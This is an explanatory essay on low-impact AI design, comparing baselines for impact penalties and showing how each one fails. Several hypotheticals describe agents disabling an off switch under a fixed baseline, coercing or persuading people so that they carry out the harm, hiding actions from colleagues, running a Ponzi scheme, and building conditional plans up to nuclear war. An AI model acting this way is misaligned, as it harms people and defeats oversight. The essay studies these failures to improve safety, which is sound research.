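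Suppose the visitor breaks the vase 10% of the time if the robot stands still and 20% of the time if it is vacuuming. One day the robot vacuums and the visitor breaks the vase. If every accident that happens with a still robot would also happen with a vacuuming one, there is a 50% chance that the vase would have broken anyway. If the noise causes one set of accidents and prevents another, the chance is 0. The robot's expected penalty could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

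Lally and colleagues derive formulas for the limits of such ranges. Without further assumptions, the range is often 0 to 100%, and the uncertainty compounds over several steps. They narrow the range by assuming, among other things, that seeing an outcome can't make that outcome less likely in the imagined case. In the vacuuming example, this raises the lower limit from 0 to 10%.

The method also allows for probabilities the agent estimated from limited data. If the robot knows only that the 10% figure lies between 5% and 15%, the range runs from 5% to 75%. More data can shrink the range back to between 10% and 50%, but narrowing it further requires stronger assumptions. A better world model therefore removes only part of the uncertainty about a fixed-luck baseline.

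### Foresight and hindsight

Holding chance outcomes fixed helps with the visitor but worsens the problem of chaotic effects. If every other disturbance stays the same, the robot's draught determines whether the storm comes, so the full difference between a storm and no storm counts as the robot's impact. In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, the philosopher Park (2023) describes how a slight change anywhere in a chaotic system can alter distant events, even though those events are statistically independent of the change. A later version of the paper finds that theories of causation disagree about whether a butterfly's flap causes a tornado. A baseline that holds chance outcomes fixed would count the tornado as an effect of the flap, while one that averages over them would not.

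Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to count only effects the AI could have predicted. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by that one vote. They argue that the breakfast should not count as high impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election.

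This is reasonable as long as the AI can't tell which breakfast will help Alice. Suppose apricots would help Alice on half of all possible election mornings and biscuits would help her on the other half. Without the AI, the voter would have had biscuits. An AI that knows the voter well can tell 90% of the time which kind of morning it is.

| Comparison | Change in Alice's chance of winning |
|---|---|
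| In hindsight, after apricots elected her | 1 |
| Apricots and biscuits, using the AI's forecast that morning | 0.8 |
| Always serving apricots, averaged over mornings | 0 |
| Serving whichever breakfast helps Alice, averaged over mornings | 0.4 |

As the AI gets to know the voter better, its forecast approaches what it would know in hindsight, and even an AI that serves apricots out of habit receives a large penalty. Lindner and colleagues propose measuring impact with probabilities that average over all disturbances the agent didn't cause, but as of 2021 they knew of no method that did this. Their formula compares the agent's sequence of actions with the baseline's, while the last two rows of the table suggest comparing policies instead. Apricots by themselves don't favour either candidate, but an AI that chooses breakfast to help Alice does favour her, and averaging over mornings shows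 this only if the comparison includes how the AI chooses.

Arbital objects to counting only foreseeable effects, asking whether an AI could then release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Suppose the poison is certain to kill one person in a town of 1,000. The AI would predict an increase of only 0.001 in each resident's probability of dying, but it would also predict with certainty one more death in the town. The objection is serious for a penalty based only on effects on individuals, but less so for one that includes the right totals.

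### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by the answers to millions or billions of varied questions. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same answers count as equivalent, even if their atoms are in different places. This is called coarse graining. The AI doesn't need to measure the answers, only to estimate how its being switched on changes their probabilities:

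R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

X means the AI is on, and ¬X means it is off. V_w is the complete list of answers in world w. The penalty R is the largest change in the probability of any complete list. The questions must not be too closely tied to the AI. Its own electricity use would be a poor choice, but the whole country's might be suitable because the AI's share could be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

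The idea is that a powerful AI would find it hard to take control of the world without changing some of the answers. But the formula has a weakness when there are many questions. Suppose one question is whether a wall is standing, and 20 others are about the weather, each with a 50% chance of a yes. The AI knocks the wall down and leaves the weather alone. Any complete list of answers has a probability of at most one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so R can't be larger than that.

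Naiff and Goel offer a version that takes the expected value of the largest difference between the two sets of answers. If the AI samples the two futures separately, this version has the opposite problem, because the weather will almost always differ in some respect.

| Measure | Doing nothing | Knocking down the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the probability of a complete list | 0 | 0.000001 |
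| Expected largest difference in any answer, separate draws | 0.999999 | 1 |
| Largest change in the probability of any one answer | 0 | 1 |

The third measure works best here. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of their formula could also work, and Naiff and Goel present theirs as only one possibility. The example therefore counts more against these formulas than against coarse graining.

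The choice of questions matters more. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that realises its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the measure counts displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would count as trivial by comparison. A less capable AI wouldn't have predicted the shift in orbits, so this fault in the questions would appear only as the AI's predictions improved.

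Lindner and colleagues see two further limits. Because the world is chaotic, small actions can still change the answers to some coarse questions, such as what the weather will be on a particular day. An advanced agent may also do better if it chooses its own features, and designers then lose control over how fine those features are. An agent forecasting online sales might start with total demand and later model each customer separately. If the penalty uses the same features, it starts counting changes in individual purchases that previously cancelled out in the total.

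### When the model's categories change

An agent may also replace its basic categories instead of refining them. Arbital gives the example of a penalty on how far atoms move compared with a null action. If the AI starts to model the world as quarks and finds no atoms in it, the measure might return zero for everything. The AI might also adopt a model in which every action affects everything, so the penalty is always at its maximum. Either change could happen after training, in which case the AI would have behaved safely in every test.

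Naiff and Goel worry that an agent's concept of low impact will "splinter" in this way as its world model improves. They found very little research on this problem for impact measures, and the closest work they mention concerns goals in general. Peter de Blanc gave an early mathematical treatment in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He considers an agent that has come to believe a new model, O₁, but whose goal still refers to the states of an old one, O₀. Until the agent translates the goal, it can't tell which of the new states it should want.

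De Blanc's solution is a map φ that takes each state in the new model to a state in the old one, or to several states with different probabilities. The agent can then score a new state by translating it with φ and applying U, which scores the old states. The agent looks for φ together with a map in the other direction, and chooses the pair that makes each model match the other as closely as possible, both in how its states respond to actions and in what the agent would observe.

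In the paper's example, an agent believes that a corridor has four locations and then learns that it has five. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times and reported the best map between the two models. The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, and the map translated this goal correctly.

We can use the same map to translate an impact penalty. Suppose the agent pushes a trolley along the corridor instead of moving itself, and loses 1 point for each old location between the trolley and the trolley's baseline position.

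| Trolley's new location | Old location under φ | Penalty for pushing it one location right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | about 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | – |

The penalty for a push in the middle is now half that for a push near either end, although all four pushes move the trolley equally far. This may be acceptable, since the total penalty for pushing it the whole way is still 3 points. Leaving the trolley in location 3 causes a more serious problem. If the agent translates the actual and baseline positions separately, it will assign them to different old locations about half the time, so doing nothing will have an expected penalty of 0.5. To avoid this, the agent has to check whether the two positions are the same before translating them, or translate both with the same random draw.

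De Blanc's method can find several possible maps, and De Blanc notes that it isn't practical for large models. One alternative is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the readings only stand in for what designers care about, and the agent may manipulate them. Armstrong and Levinstein accept something similar for their questions. They would allow the stock exchange's closing numbers to be defined as whatever signal comes along a certain wire. They expect this to work because the AI would have to keep a huge number of such signals close to the baseline at once.

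### When silence is an action

The agent must also translate the no-op into its new model. De Blanc assumes that the set of commands the agent can send stays the same, and leaves open what to do if its motors are replaced. Under that assumption, "emit no command" stays the same command in the new model, but the agent may have misunderstood what happens when it sends nothing.

Suppose an agent controls a gate that holds back a reservoir. It can send "open", "hold" or no command. In its first model, the gate moves only on command, so in the baseline the gate stays shut and the field below stays dry. Later it learns that the gate has its own controller, which treats a minute of silence as a fault and opens the gate for safety. Sending no command therefore works as a signal to open the gate, and the field floods in the new baseline.

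The agent could keep "no command" as its no-op, or it could switch to "hold", which now does what silence once seemed to do.

| No-op after learning | Penalty if the field stays dry | Penalty if the field floods |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 1 | 0 |
| "Hold" | 0 | 1 |

If the agent keeps the old no-op, it can flood the field without a penalty by staying silent or sending "open", and it incurs one for keeping the field dry. An agent that learned only new probabilities for the no-op's outcomes, as in the gridworld experiments, would end up in the first row. To reach the second row, it would also have to reconsider which action should count as doing nothing.

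"Hold" is an easy choice here because it reproduces the only effect anyone had in mind. But silence may have seemed to do several things, such as keeping the gate shut and leaving a pump off. If "hold" also starts the pump, no command does both, and somebody has to decide whether the gate or the pump matters more. The old model can't settle this, because in that model silence did both and no choice was needed.

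Krakovna and colleagues point out that some environments may not provide a suitable no-op, and leave the choice of baseline to future work. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, a world in which the AI is never switched on, doesn't require a no-op. In their design, the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The forum post *The mathematics of reduced impact* describes a similar device. This wouldn't help with the reservoir, because an AI that never starts also sends no commands, so the gate opens.

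## How other actors' reactions enter the baseline

The reservoir gate opens because its controller treats silence as a fault, and people often treat an agent's silence the same way. When a machine they rely on does nothing, they restart it, repair it or get the job done some other way. Once an agent learns this, it includes their reactions when predicting what will follow from inaction, so its baseline changes.

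### When somebody notices

Suppose a pharmacy's robot has to deliver medicine to a house, and the delivery is worth 1. The robot can go around a neighbour's flower bed or cut across it. Cutting across saves time worth another 0.3 but crushes the flowers. The penalty weight is 1, and the penalty depends only on the probability that the flowers end up crushed.

At first, a pharmacy's delivery robot predicts that nothing will happen to a flower bed if it stays put. Once it learns that a clerk would notice and send a van, its "doing nothing" baseline includes a 90% chance that the van drives over the flowers. If nobody had ever switched the robot on, the pharmacy would still be using a bicycle courier, who keeps to the path.

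| Baseline | Cut across | Go around | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op, before learning | 0.3 | **1** | 0 |
| No-op, after learning | **1.2** | 0.1 | 0 |
| Never switched on, after learning | 0.3 | **1** | −0.9 |

With the no-op baseline, the robot starts crushing flowers once it estimates the probability of van damage at more than 0.35. In the wall example, the demolition crew was coming whatever the agent did, but here the van comes only if the robot stays put, so the robot's inaction would cause the damage that excuses crushing the flowers. Counting only damage doesn't help, because going around would score 1 and cutting across would still score 1.2.

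The last row differs because the clerk was counting on the robot, so a running robot that does nothing has a different effect from having no robot at all. The neighbour loses a flower bed that would have survived in a world that never had the robot, and the robot receives a penalty of 0.9 for its silence. Naiff and Goel define the initial-inaction baseline as the world where the agent "has never acted at all", which fits both a robot standing idle and one still in its crate. Designers have to choose between the two, and the choice matters once anyone is watching the robot, because people may act differently when it is idle than when it is absent.

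### A world where nobody switched the AI on

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the signal that starts the AI never arrives. They concede in a footnote that people in that world would probably try again to start it.

This can undermine the comparison. Suppose that after a failed start, the pharmacy would press the button again 95% of the time and call the courier otherwise. The robot would then usually run in the baseline too, and the state of the flowers there would depend on what it did after the restart.

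| Prediction about the restarted robot | Payoff for cutting across | Payoff for going around |
|---|---|---|
| It would cut across | **1.25** | 0.05 |
| It would go around | 0.3 | **1** |

The robot's best route becomes whichever one it expects its restarted self to take, so the penalty no longer determines whether the flowers survive. People might also conclude that the design was faulty and build a different AI. In the discussion of a 2018 analysis by Turner, one participant noted that a similar enough replacement would run the same calculation about its own failure to start. The participant asked where this would end.

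Armstrong proposed a remedy in a 2015 forum post, *humans get different counterfactuals*. The starting signal passes through two gates. The first blocks it 1% of the time, and the second blocks it with a tiny probability ε. The operators can't tell which gate blocked the signal. The AI uses a failure at the second gate as its baseline, but operators who see a failure will assume it happened at the first, since

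P(first gate | failure) ≈ 1 − 100ε

If ε is one in a million, the odds are about 10,000 to 1. A failure with a 1% chance is common enough that the operators can agree beforehand to leave the AI off and call the courier. The post lists a second danger of building a baseline on a nearly impossible event, which is that the event could shock the operators into abandoning their whole picture of the world. A 1% failure won't do that.

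The remedy replaces a guess about how people would react if surprised with a plan they have made. But the plan has to last for the whole period the penalty covers. If the AI learns that the manager always gives up on such plans after a week, the baseline will again include a restarted AI from the second week on.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest another method for making the AI disregard later attempts to start it, though they don't work out the details. The method comes from *Acausal trade barriers*, another of Armstrong's forum posts, which describes two AIs that cooperate without communicating because each expects the other to reason as it does. One values paperclips and the other staples. Each can make either one of the item it values or ten of the item the other values. If they cooperate by making each other's items, each gets ten of the item it values instead of one.

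To break this up, Armstrong subtracts from the first AI's score p the score it would expect if it had never been switched on:

p′ = p − E(p | never switched on)

The staple AI can't tell whether the paperclip AI exists, so it would make ten paperclips either way. Cooperation is therefore worth 10 − 10 = 0 to the paperclip AI, and making its own paperclip is worth 1 − 0 = 1. If the staple AI made paperclips only after confirming that the paperclip AI was running, the subtracted term would be 0, and cooperation would again be worth 10. People usually can check whether an AI is running, which limits what the method could do about restarts.

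Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore also put the AI in a sealed box. The box is meant to hide whether the AI is on, so that people behave the same way in either case until one of its decisions affects them. Any message from the box would reveal that the AI is on, so Armstrong and Levinstein consider adding a stand-in, such as a person or a chatbot, that writes a message if the AI is off. The AI would then have an incentive to imitate the stand-in perfectly, which would be safe but useless.

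An AI penalized for its effects on the world can still give useful advice if the penalty compares only worlds where the advice turned out well. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random pick replaces its recommendation if the AI is off. A year later, the owners announce whether the stock outperformed all the others. The penalty compares the world in which the AI's recommendation won with the one in which a random pick won. The owners get rich in both, so whatever they do with the money adds nothing to the penalty. Without this kind of allowance, an AI that found a cure for cancer might lower its penalty by keeping the cure secret.

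### Two players

A robot that works among people can't be confined to a box. Turner (2018) examines how such a machine, M, could separate its own effects from those of a human, H, who can stand for everyone else. E(h, m) is the set of effects that follow if the human does h and the machine does m, and h|m is what the human does after seeing m.

In the simplest case, each player chooses once and neither sees the other's choice first. M can subtract what would have happened if it had done nothing:

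E(h, m) − E(h, ∅)

This comparison correctly counts M's own effects against M. Turner calls it the naive counterfactual because it fails once the players take several turns and respond to each other. Suppose M switches on a light, and H sees it and opens a window. If M had done nothing, H would have left the window shut, so the comparison counts both the light and the open window against M.

Turner's first correction has H respond in the comparison world as if M had acted, although M does nothing there:

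E(h|m, m) − E(h|m, ∅)

Now H opens the window in both worlds, and M is penalized only for the light. This works as long as M's actions don't change what H is able to do. But suppose M pushes a vase to where H can reach it, and H decides to break it. In the comparison world, H still tries to break the vase, but it is out of reach and survives. M is therefore penalized for the breakage even though H chose it.

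The next version compares, at each turn, M's plan up to and including that turn's action with the same plan stopped just before it. When H strikes, the vase is already on the left in both worlds, so M's action on that turn doesn't affect whether it breaks. This exempts H's choice only if the comparison for the earlier push also leaves out H's reply.

Stopping a plan halfway creates a new problem. If M plans to push a vase off a table and then catch it, a comparison that stops the plan after the push predicts a broken vase. Turner therefore counts an effect only if it also occurs when M carries out the whole plan.

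| What M pays for | Light and window | Pushed vase | Caught vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive counterfactual | light, window | push, breakage | no breakage |
| H responds as if M had acted | light | push, breakage | no breakage |
| Turn by turn | light | push | a breakage that never happens |
| Turn by turn, actual effects only | light | push | no breakage |

The number of simulations the final version needs grows with the length of the plan but not with the number of people. Turner assumes that M perfectly predicts everyone's behaviour and every consequence, and that it can identify all the relevant agents in its surroundings. Turner expected the second assumption to be hard to meet and saw no way around it.

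An agent that is still learning will sometimes misjudge whether an event is another actor's choice. Suppose a robot leaves a trolley in a doorway, and the door closes and crushes it. While the robot believes the door is automatic, it counts the damage as its own effect and incurs a penalty. If it then learns that a porter closes the door by hand, it attributes the damage to the porter's choice and the penalty disappears, even though its prediction of what would happen to the trolley hasn't changed.

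Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, put part of this on a formal footing. In their main example, an AI suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override it. A different suggestion might help the patient only because it would have provoked a different response from the clinician. To isolate this part, they compare three worlds:

1. The AI makes the alternative suggestion, and the clinician responds to it.
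2. The AI makes its original suggestion.
3. The AI acts as in the second world, but the clinician acts as in the first.

The difference between the third and second worlds is the effect that runs through the clinician. If we take inaction as the original action, the third world is the one in Turner's first correction, where the human responds as if the machine had acted. Subtracting the effect that runs through the human from the total effect leaves exactly what that correction charges to the machine:

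(world 1 − world 2) − (world 3 − world 2) = world 1 − world 3

The formal version therefore has the same problem with the pushed vase. In the third world H hits nothing, so the formal version attributes all of the breakage to the machine and none to H.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also show that data and a correct causal diagram are generally not enough to calculate these effects. They need a further assumption, which they call noise monotonicity, about how hidden random influences act on each variable. In their simulations, other agents' behaviour often accounted for much of an action's effect.

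### Restraining people or working through them

Turner's final version exempts people's choices from the penalty, which creates a new problem. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering parts to a locked workshop. Once it has unlocked the door, colleagues will come in and use the materials, a change that the deviation measure scores at 0.8. Locking the door again would reduce the robot's reward by 0.1. Inside, a rack of shelves is in its way. Removing the rack would earn the robot another 0.3 but carry a penalty of 0.5. The robot could instead persuade a colleague to remove it, which would reduce its reward by 0.05.

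| | Colleagues' choices count | Colleagues' choices are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | 0.2 | 1 |
| Lock the door again | **0.9** | 0.9 |
| Leave it open and remove the rack | 0 | 0.8 |
| Leave it open and have a colleague remove the rack | −0.05 | **1.25** |

If the robot is penalized for what its colleagues do, it locks them out. This is clinginess, an agent's tendency to restrain other actors because it counts their effects as its own. Without that penalty, the robot gets a colleague to do the damage. Neither rule produces the behavior the designers wanted, which is shown in the first row.

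Clinginess can become extreme when the agent's task is important. If an agent with the initial-inaction baseline saves the Earth from an asteroid, everything people do afterwards departs from the baseline, because in the baseline the asteroid killed them.

Not penalizing the machine for people's choices is no better because, as Turner pointed out, the machine could then threaten or coerce people into carrying out its plan. To prevent this, designers would have to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who decides to break it after seeing what the machine did. Turner doubted that anyone could make this distinction without difficult value judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

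Turner mentions the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Breaking the pushed vase required both the push and the blow, so the rule would assign half the breakage to each player. But if the machine's threat and the human's blow were both necessary, the rule would also assign the machine half. The rule measures how much each contribution mattered, which doesn't determine whether one player coerced the other.

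Later in 2018, Turner took a different approach in an early version of attainable utility preservation. It measures only what the agent itself could achieve, so it doesn't need to assign effects to anyone. Its stepwise baseline also removes one form of clinginess, because relocking the workshop can't lower the penalty for having unlocked it.

The inaction rollout for unlocking the door, which predicts what happens if the agent unlocks it and then does nothing, already includes the colleagues' reactions. A reader of Turner's proposal thought this was desirable because the agent would prefer actions that cause less upheaval. Turner agreed that a reasonable person would use such foresight well, but worried that an agent would restrict people's reactions before it acted. For example, it could disable the colleagues' keys first. It could also hide what it had done so that they wouldn't react.

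Turner's answer was to add a rule called intent verification. The agent receives a prohibitive penalty for any action that doesn't advance its task more than doing nothing would. Disabling keys doesn't help with a delivery, so the rule would forbid it. The rule has to be applied to small enough actions, because an agent could otherwise combine the concealment with a useful step. The rule would also allow restraints that help with the task, such as keeping colleagues out of the workshop if they would slow the robot down.

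*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) offers a way to remove the gain from working through people. In its main example, an AI could earn more by changing its users' preferences, so the paper proposes training it only on the part of its reward that its actions produce without passing through those preferences. If we treat the colleagues' choices in the workshop the same way, the robot no longer earns 0.3 when a colleague removes the rack, so talking the colleague into it scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If the penalty also exempts colleagues' choices, leaving the door open scores 1 and becomes the best option.

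This approach is the most promising answer to the trade-off, because it treats people's choices the same way in the reward as in the penalty. It removes the motive for manipulation, which the paper distinguishes from trying not to influence people, so an agent trained this way could still mislead someone by accident without penalty. It would also be a poor design for teachers and advisers, whose work succeeds only through other people's decisions.

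Designers could also measure the restraint directly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies AI assistants that help one person at the expense of a bystander. It uses empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions can affect what happens next. The bystander's different actions lead to different futures when a reference assistant acts at random, but a trained assistant may make them all lead to the same one. If a colleague can enter the workshop or stay out, with different results, the colleague has one bit of influence. Locking the door reduces that to zero, even if the colleague had planned to stay out and so the final state is the same.

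An empowerment penalty could therefore detect clinginess that a comparison of outcomes would miss. But it also relies on a baseline, the random assistant, and the agent still needs a model of how people's options would develop alongside that assistant.

Learning about people's plans can make an agent safer. Turner describes an agent that thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a human will shut it down. Its task reward is at most 1, and the penalty for disabling its off switch is 0.002. Then the agent sees the human preparing to use the switch. If it revises the probability to 95%, the penalty rises to 1.9 and the agent lets the human proceed. If its baseline had stayed fixed at its first prediction, the agent would have had a reason to prevent the shutdown.

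### Two AIs and a laser

In a 2015 forum post, *high impact from low impact*, Armstrong also tried to use a baseline that deliberately ignores another actor. In the post's example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and people want an AI to aim a laser at it. A single low-impact AI would refuse, because saving the planet is a very large impact. Armstrong therefore divides the job between two AIs, called Alice and Bob in a later version by Armstrong and Levinstein.

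Alice supplies the laser's horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Alice is penalized only for her effects in worlds where Bob is off. The vertical coordinate is wrong in those worlds and the laser misses, so her correct coordinate changes almost nothing and she provides it. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, so both coordinates are correct and the laser destroys the asteroid.

Nobody has to deceive either AI. Alice may be almost certain that Bob is on, but she gives no weight to what happens in that case. One reader of the post objected that she should allow for the right vertical coordinate coming from another source. Another pointed out that the asteroid hits in the worlds she cares about, so she has no reason to avoid harm that would occur only after the impact. For example, she could run a Ponzi scheme to buy more computers, as long as none of the investors wanted their money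 back before the asteroid hit.

The design also requires that Alice never finds out about Bob. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine Alice and Bob as robots that can move around and see each other. They expect Alice's behaviour to become undefined, because she must still act as if Bob were off and so has to explain what she sees in some other way.

A calculation shows why. Suppose that if Bob is off, there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody else has built a similar machine to aim the laser. There is also a one-in-four-million chance that a camera fault would make Alice see such a machine when there is none. Ignoring lucky shots, her penalty is the probability that the laser hits if she gives the right coordinate. Before she looks, this is 0.000001. After she sees Bob at work, it is

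(1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/1,000,000 + 1/4,000,000) = 0.8

If giving the coordinate is worth 0.5 to her and the penalty weight is 1, she now refuses. The second machine is four times as likely as the camera fault. If those odds were reversed, the result would be 0.2 and she would carry on. Her decision therefore depends on the ratio between two remote possibilities that nobody had any reason to estimate carefully. More evidence about Bob can't correct this, because she has to explain that evidence away too.

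In the earlier cases, learning moved the baseline to a new prediction that was at least sensible, but here the baseline is sensible only while the agent remains ignorant.

Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI build a robot that would apply a general idea of low impact in the world where both AIs are on. *high impact from low impact continued* points out that Alice's penalty doesn't cover that world, so she could build a robot that behaves well if Bob is off and completely differently if he is on. Even "do nothing if Bob is off, and start a nuclear war if he is on" counts as low impact by her standard. Armstrong suggested checking whether a superintelligent observer could tell from Alice's output that Bob's status mattered to her.

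*Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* tries to rule out such conditional plans by restricting the terms in which Alice can define the robot's goals. "Nuclear war" is an acceptable term, but "nuclear war if and only if Bob is on" is not. Bob's status must also not change the probability of any event Z that the goals mention by more than a factor of 100:

1/100 ≤ P(Z | Bob on) / P(Z | Bob off) ≤ 100

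Seeing Bob's robot is almost impossible if Bob is off, so this observation breaks the limit, and Alice's robot can't have goals that refer to it. The asteroid impact stays within the limit because Armstrong assumes that a well-aimed laser makes it only about ten times less likely.

The limit is far too loose for disasters. If the chance of nuclear war were one in a thousand with Bob off, the rule would allow one in ten with Bob on. When a reader raised the problem, the discussion turned to lowering the factor to 2 and making a special exception for the asteroid, and Armstrong conceded that this might be the fatal flaw.

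## Outcomes that would have happened anyway

Designers use an inaction baseline so that an agent isn't penalized for harm it didn't cause. But the agent also isn't penalized for harm it does cause if that harm would have happened anyway. With an updated baseline, as in the wall example, the penalty is β times the gap between the probability of the harm if the agent acts and its probability if the agent does nothing. If the harm is certain to follow a no-op and the agent's action causes it, both probabilities are 1, so the penalty is zero. Each time the agent learns of another harm that would happen anyway, it can cause that harm itself without a penalty.

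### Three ways to kill the same fish

Suppose ten litres of cleaning fluid are enough to kill the fish in a pond. A robot that has to get rid of ten litres pours them into the pond at noon. The fish might have died that day anyway, for any of several reasons.

In a case of preemption, the robot kills the fish before a backup cause can. A rusty drum on the bank would have burst at one o'clock and spilled ten litres, killing them anyway. In a case of overdetermination, two robots each pour in ten litres at the same moment, with no drum involved, and either load alone would have killed the fish. In a case of replaceability, a hundred robots are available to dispose of a single load, and if the first refuses, a dispatcher gives the job to the next.

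Counting dead fish as 1 and live fish as 0, the comparisons at midnight are:

| | Robot pours | Robot does nothing | Robot's impact | No robot pours | Joint impact of the robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drum about to burst | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second robot pours too | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A hundred robots available | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot's own impact is zero in every row. With two robots or a hundred, it is zero because each robot is measured separately, and the fish would have lived if no robot had poured. The drum would have killed the fish even with no robots, so in that case the robot shortened their lives by an hour.

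### When no single robot makes a difference

Adding up the robots' separate impacts doesn't recover their joint impact. Suppose several robots each pour one litre into the pond.

| Robots that pour | Fish | Impact of each robot | Sum of separate impacts | Joint impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | live | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | die | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 11 | die | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When exactly ten robots pour a litre each, the fish would have lived if any one of them had done nothing. Each robot is therefore penalised for the full harm, and the penalties add up to ten times the harm. With an eleventh litre, the fish would have died even if one robot had done nothing, so no robot is penalised. Designers who trained the robots to reduce their total penalty could therefore train them to add that litre.

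Better predictions can make this worse. Suppose the pond's owner restocks it with fish and fresh water every week, and twenty robots each have a litre to get rid of. Pouring it in the pond saves a robot 0.1, and β is 1. At first, each robot thinks every other robot has a 50% chance of pouring. Its own litre matters only if exactly nine of the other nineteen pour, which has a probability of 0.18. The expected penalty exceeds the saving, so all twenty hold back.

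Each robot then learns that the others hold back, so its single litre would be harmless. The following week all twenty pour, and the fish die. After that, each robot predicts that the other nineteen will pour again, so its litre still makes no difference. They now poison the pond every week, each with an accurate world model and a penalty of zero.

Designers could instead give every robot a penalty for the group's joint impact. But a robot that held back while the other nineteen poured would still get the full penalty, so it would have no reason to hold back. The Shapley value, which Turner considered for dividing effects between a machine and a human, would split the harm equally among the robots that poured. If all twenty poured, each would get a penalty of 0.05, less than the 0.1 it saves. The designers would have to raise β above 2 to stop them, and higher for a larger group. They would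 also have to know which robots belong to the group, including any that other people own.

### Same time, same manner, same objects

In reply to the worry about inevitable harm, Turner concluded that a machine has no incentive to do extra damage just because something similar is coming. Suppose an asteroid is going to strike the Earth by default. In the final version of Turner's two-player comparison, a machine that does the same damage escapes the penalty only if it does so at the same time step, in the same way and to the same objects.

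This works for the drum. The robot kills the fish at noon and the drum would have killed them at one, so the times don't match and the robot is penalized. It doesn't work when a second robot pours the same fluid at the same moment, because the baseline then contains an exact match. A replacement robot from the same factory could also produce an exact match if it were dispatched quickly enough.

Even with the drum, the reply works less well as the agent's predictions improve. Suppose the robot knows only that the drum will burst between one and two o'clock, with every minute equally likely. The baseline probability that the fish die at 1:17 is then 1/60, so pouring at 1:17 has an impact of 0.98. If the robot learns that the drum will burst at exactly 1:17, it can pour then with zero impact. Turner assumed a machine that predicts everything perfectly, which could find an exact match whenever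 it was able to wait for one.

Exact matching can also penalise too much. If the robot's footsteps make the drum burst a minute late, the fish die at a different time than in the baseline, and the robot receives the same penalty as if it had poisoned them. The next table compares this delay with pouring at noon, for three ways of describing what happens to the fish. The last row uses Krakovna and colleagues' weighted average over the future, in which each hour counts 0.9 times as much as the hour before.

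| Description | Robot pours at noon | Robot delays the drum by a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the fish are alive at midnight | 0 | 0 |
| The minute in which the fish die | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average of the time they are alive | 0.1 | about 0.002 |

The weighted average gives the most sensible results here, because the penalty grows with how much life the fish lose. If the drum had been due to burst ten hours later, the penalty for pouring at noon would have been about 0.69. But the average still gives zero for the second robot and for the replaceable one, since the fish lose no life in those cases.

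Armstrong and Levinstein use coarse graining because, at the finest level of description, everything the AI does would count as a complete change. Every fully specified world either contains a running AI or doesn't, so it has zero probability in one of the two cases they compare.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider a much coarser test, which is whether anyone could later tell that the AI had been switched on. If no trace remains of a person who lived in nineteenth-century London, their impact was probably low. Armstrong and Levinstein measure this by how much of the evidence available decades later an ideal observer would need before the odds that the AI had been switched on changed by a factor of ten. Nobody examining the pond in fifty years could tell whether the robot or the drum killed the fish, so the robot would receive no penalty under this test.

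### Harm compared with a default

Philosophers have argued about the same cases while trying to define harm. The most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula that an AI could use:

harm = E[ max(0, U(default) − U(actual)) ]

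U(actual) is how well off the person is, and U(default) is how well off they would have been if the agent had taken some default action. The average is over everything that might have followed from the default, given what actually happened. If the default is the no-op, the measure uses an inaction baseline and counts only losses to a person.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have an 80% survival rate, so a penalty that compared survival rates with the baseline would treat them as equal. But treatment 1 kills no one, whereas half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. The expected harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and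 0.1 for treatment 2.

A second example shows why designers want to excuse an agent from losses that would have happened anyway. Alice has invested $80 and can expect about $100 back, though the return is very uncertain. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a clever trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant penalized for uncertain returns never makes the trade, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is high enough. It treats ordinary market losses as its own doing, much as an agent with a starting-state baseline treats changes in its surroundings. An assistant penalized heavily enough for harm makes the trade, because the trade can't leave Alice worse off.

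Researchers have since built the same excuse into practical methods. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), a system helps human experts make predictions, and an expert's mistake counts as harm from the system only if the expert would have been right alone.

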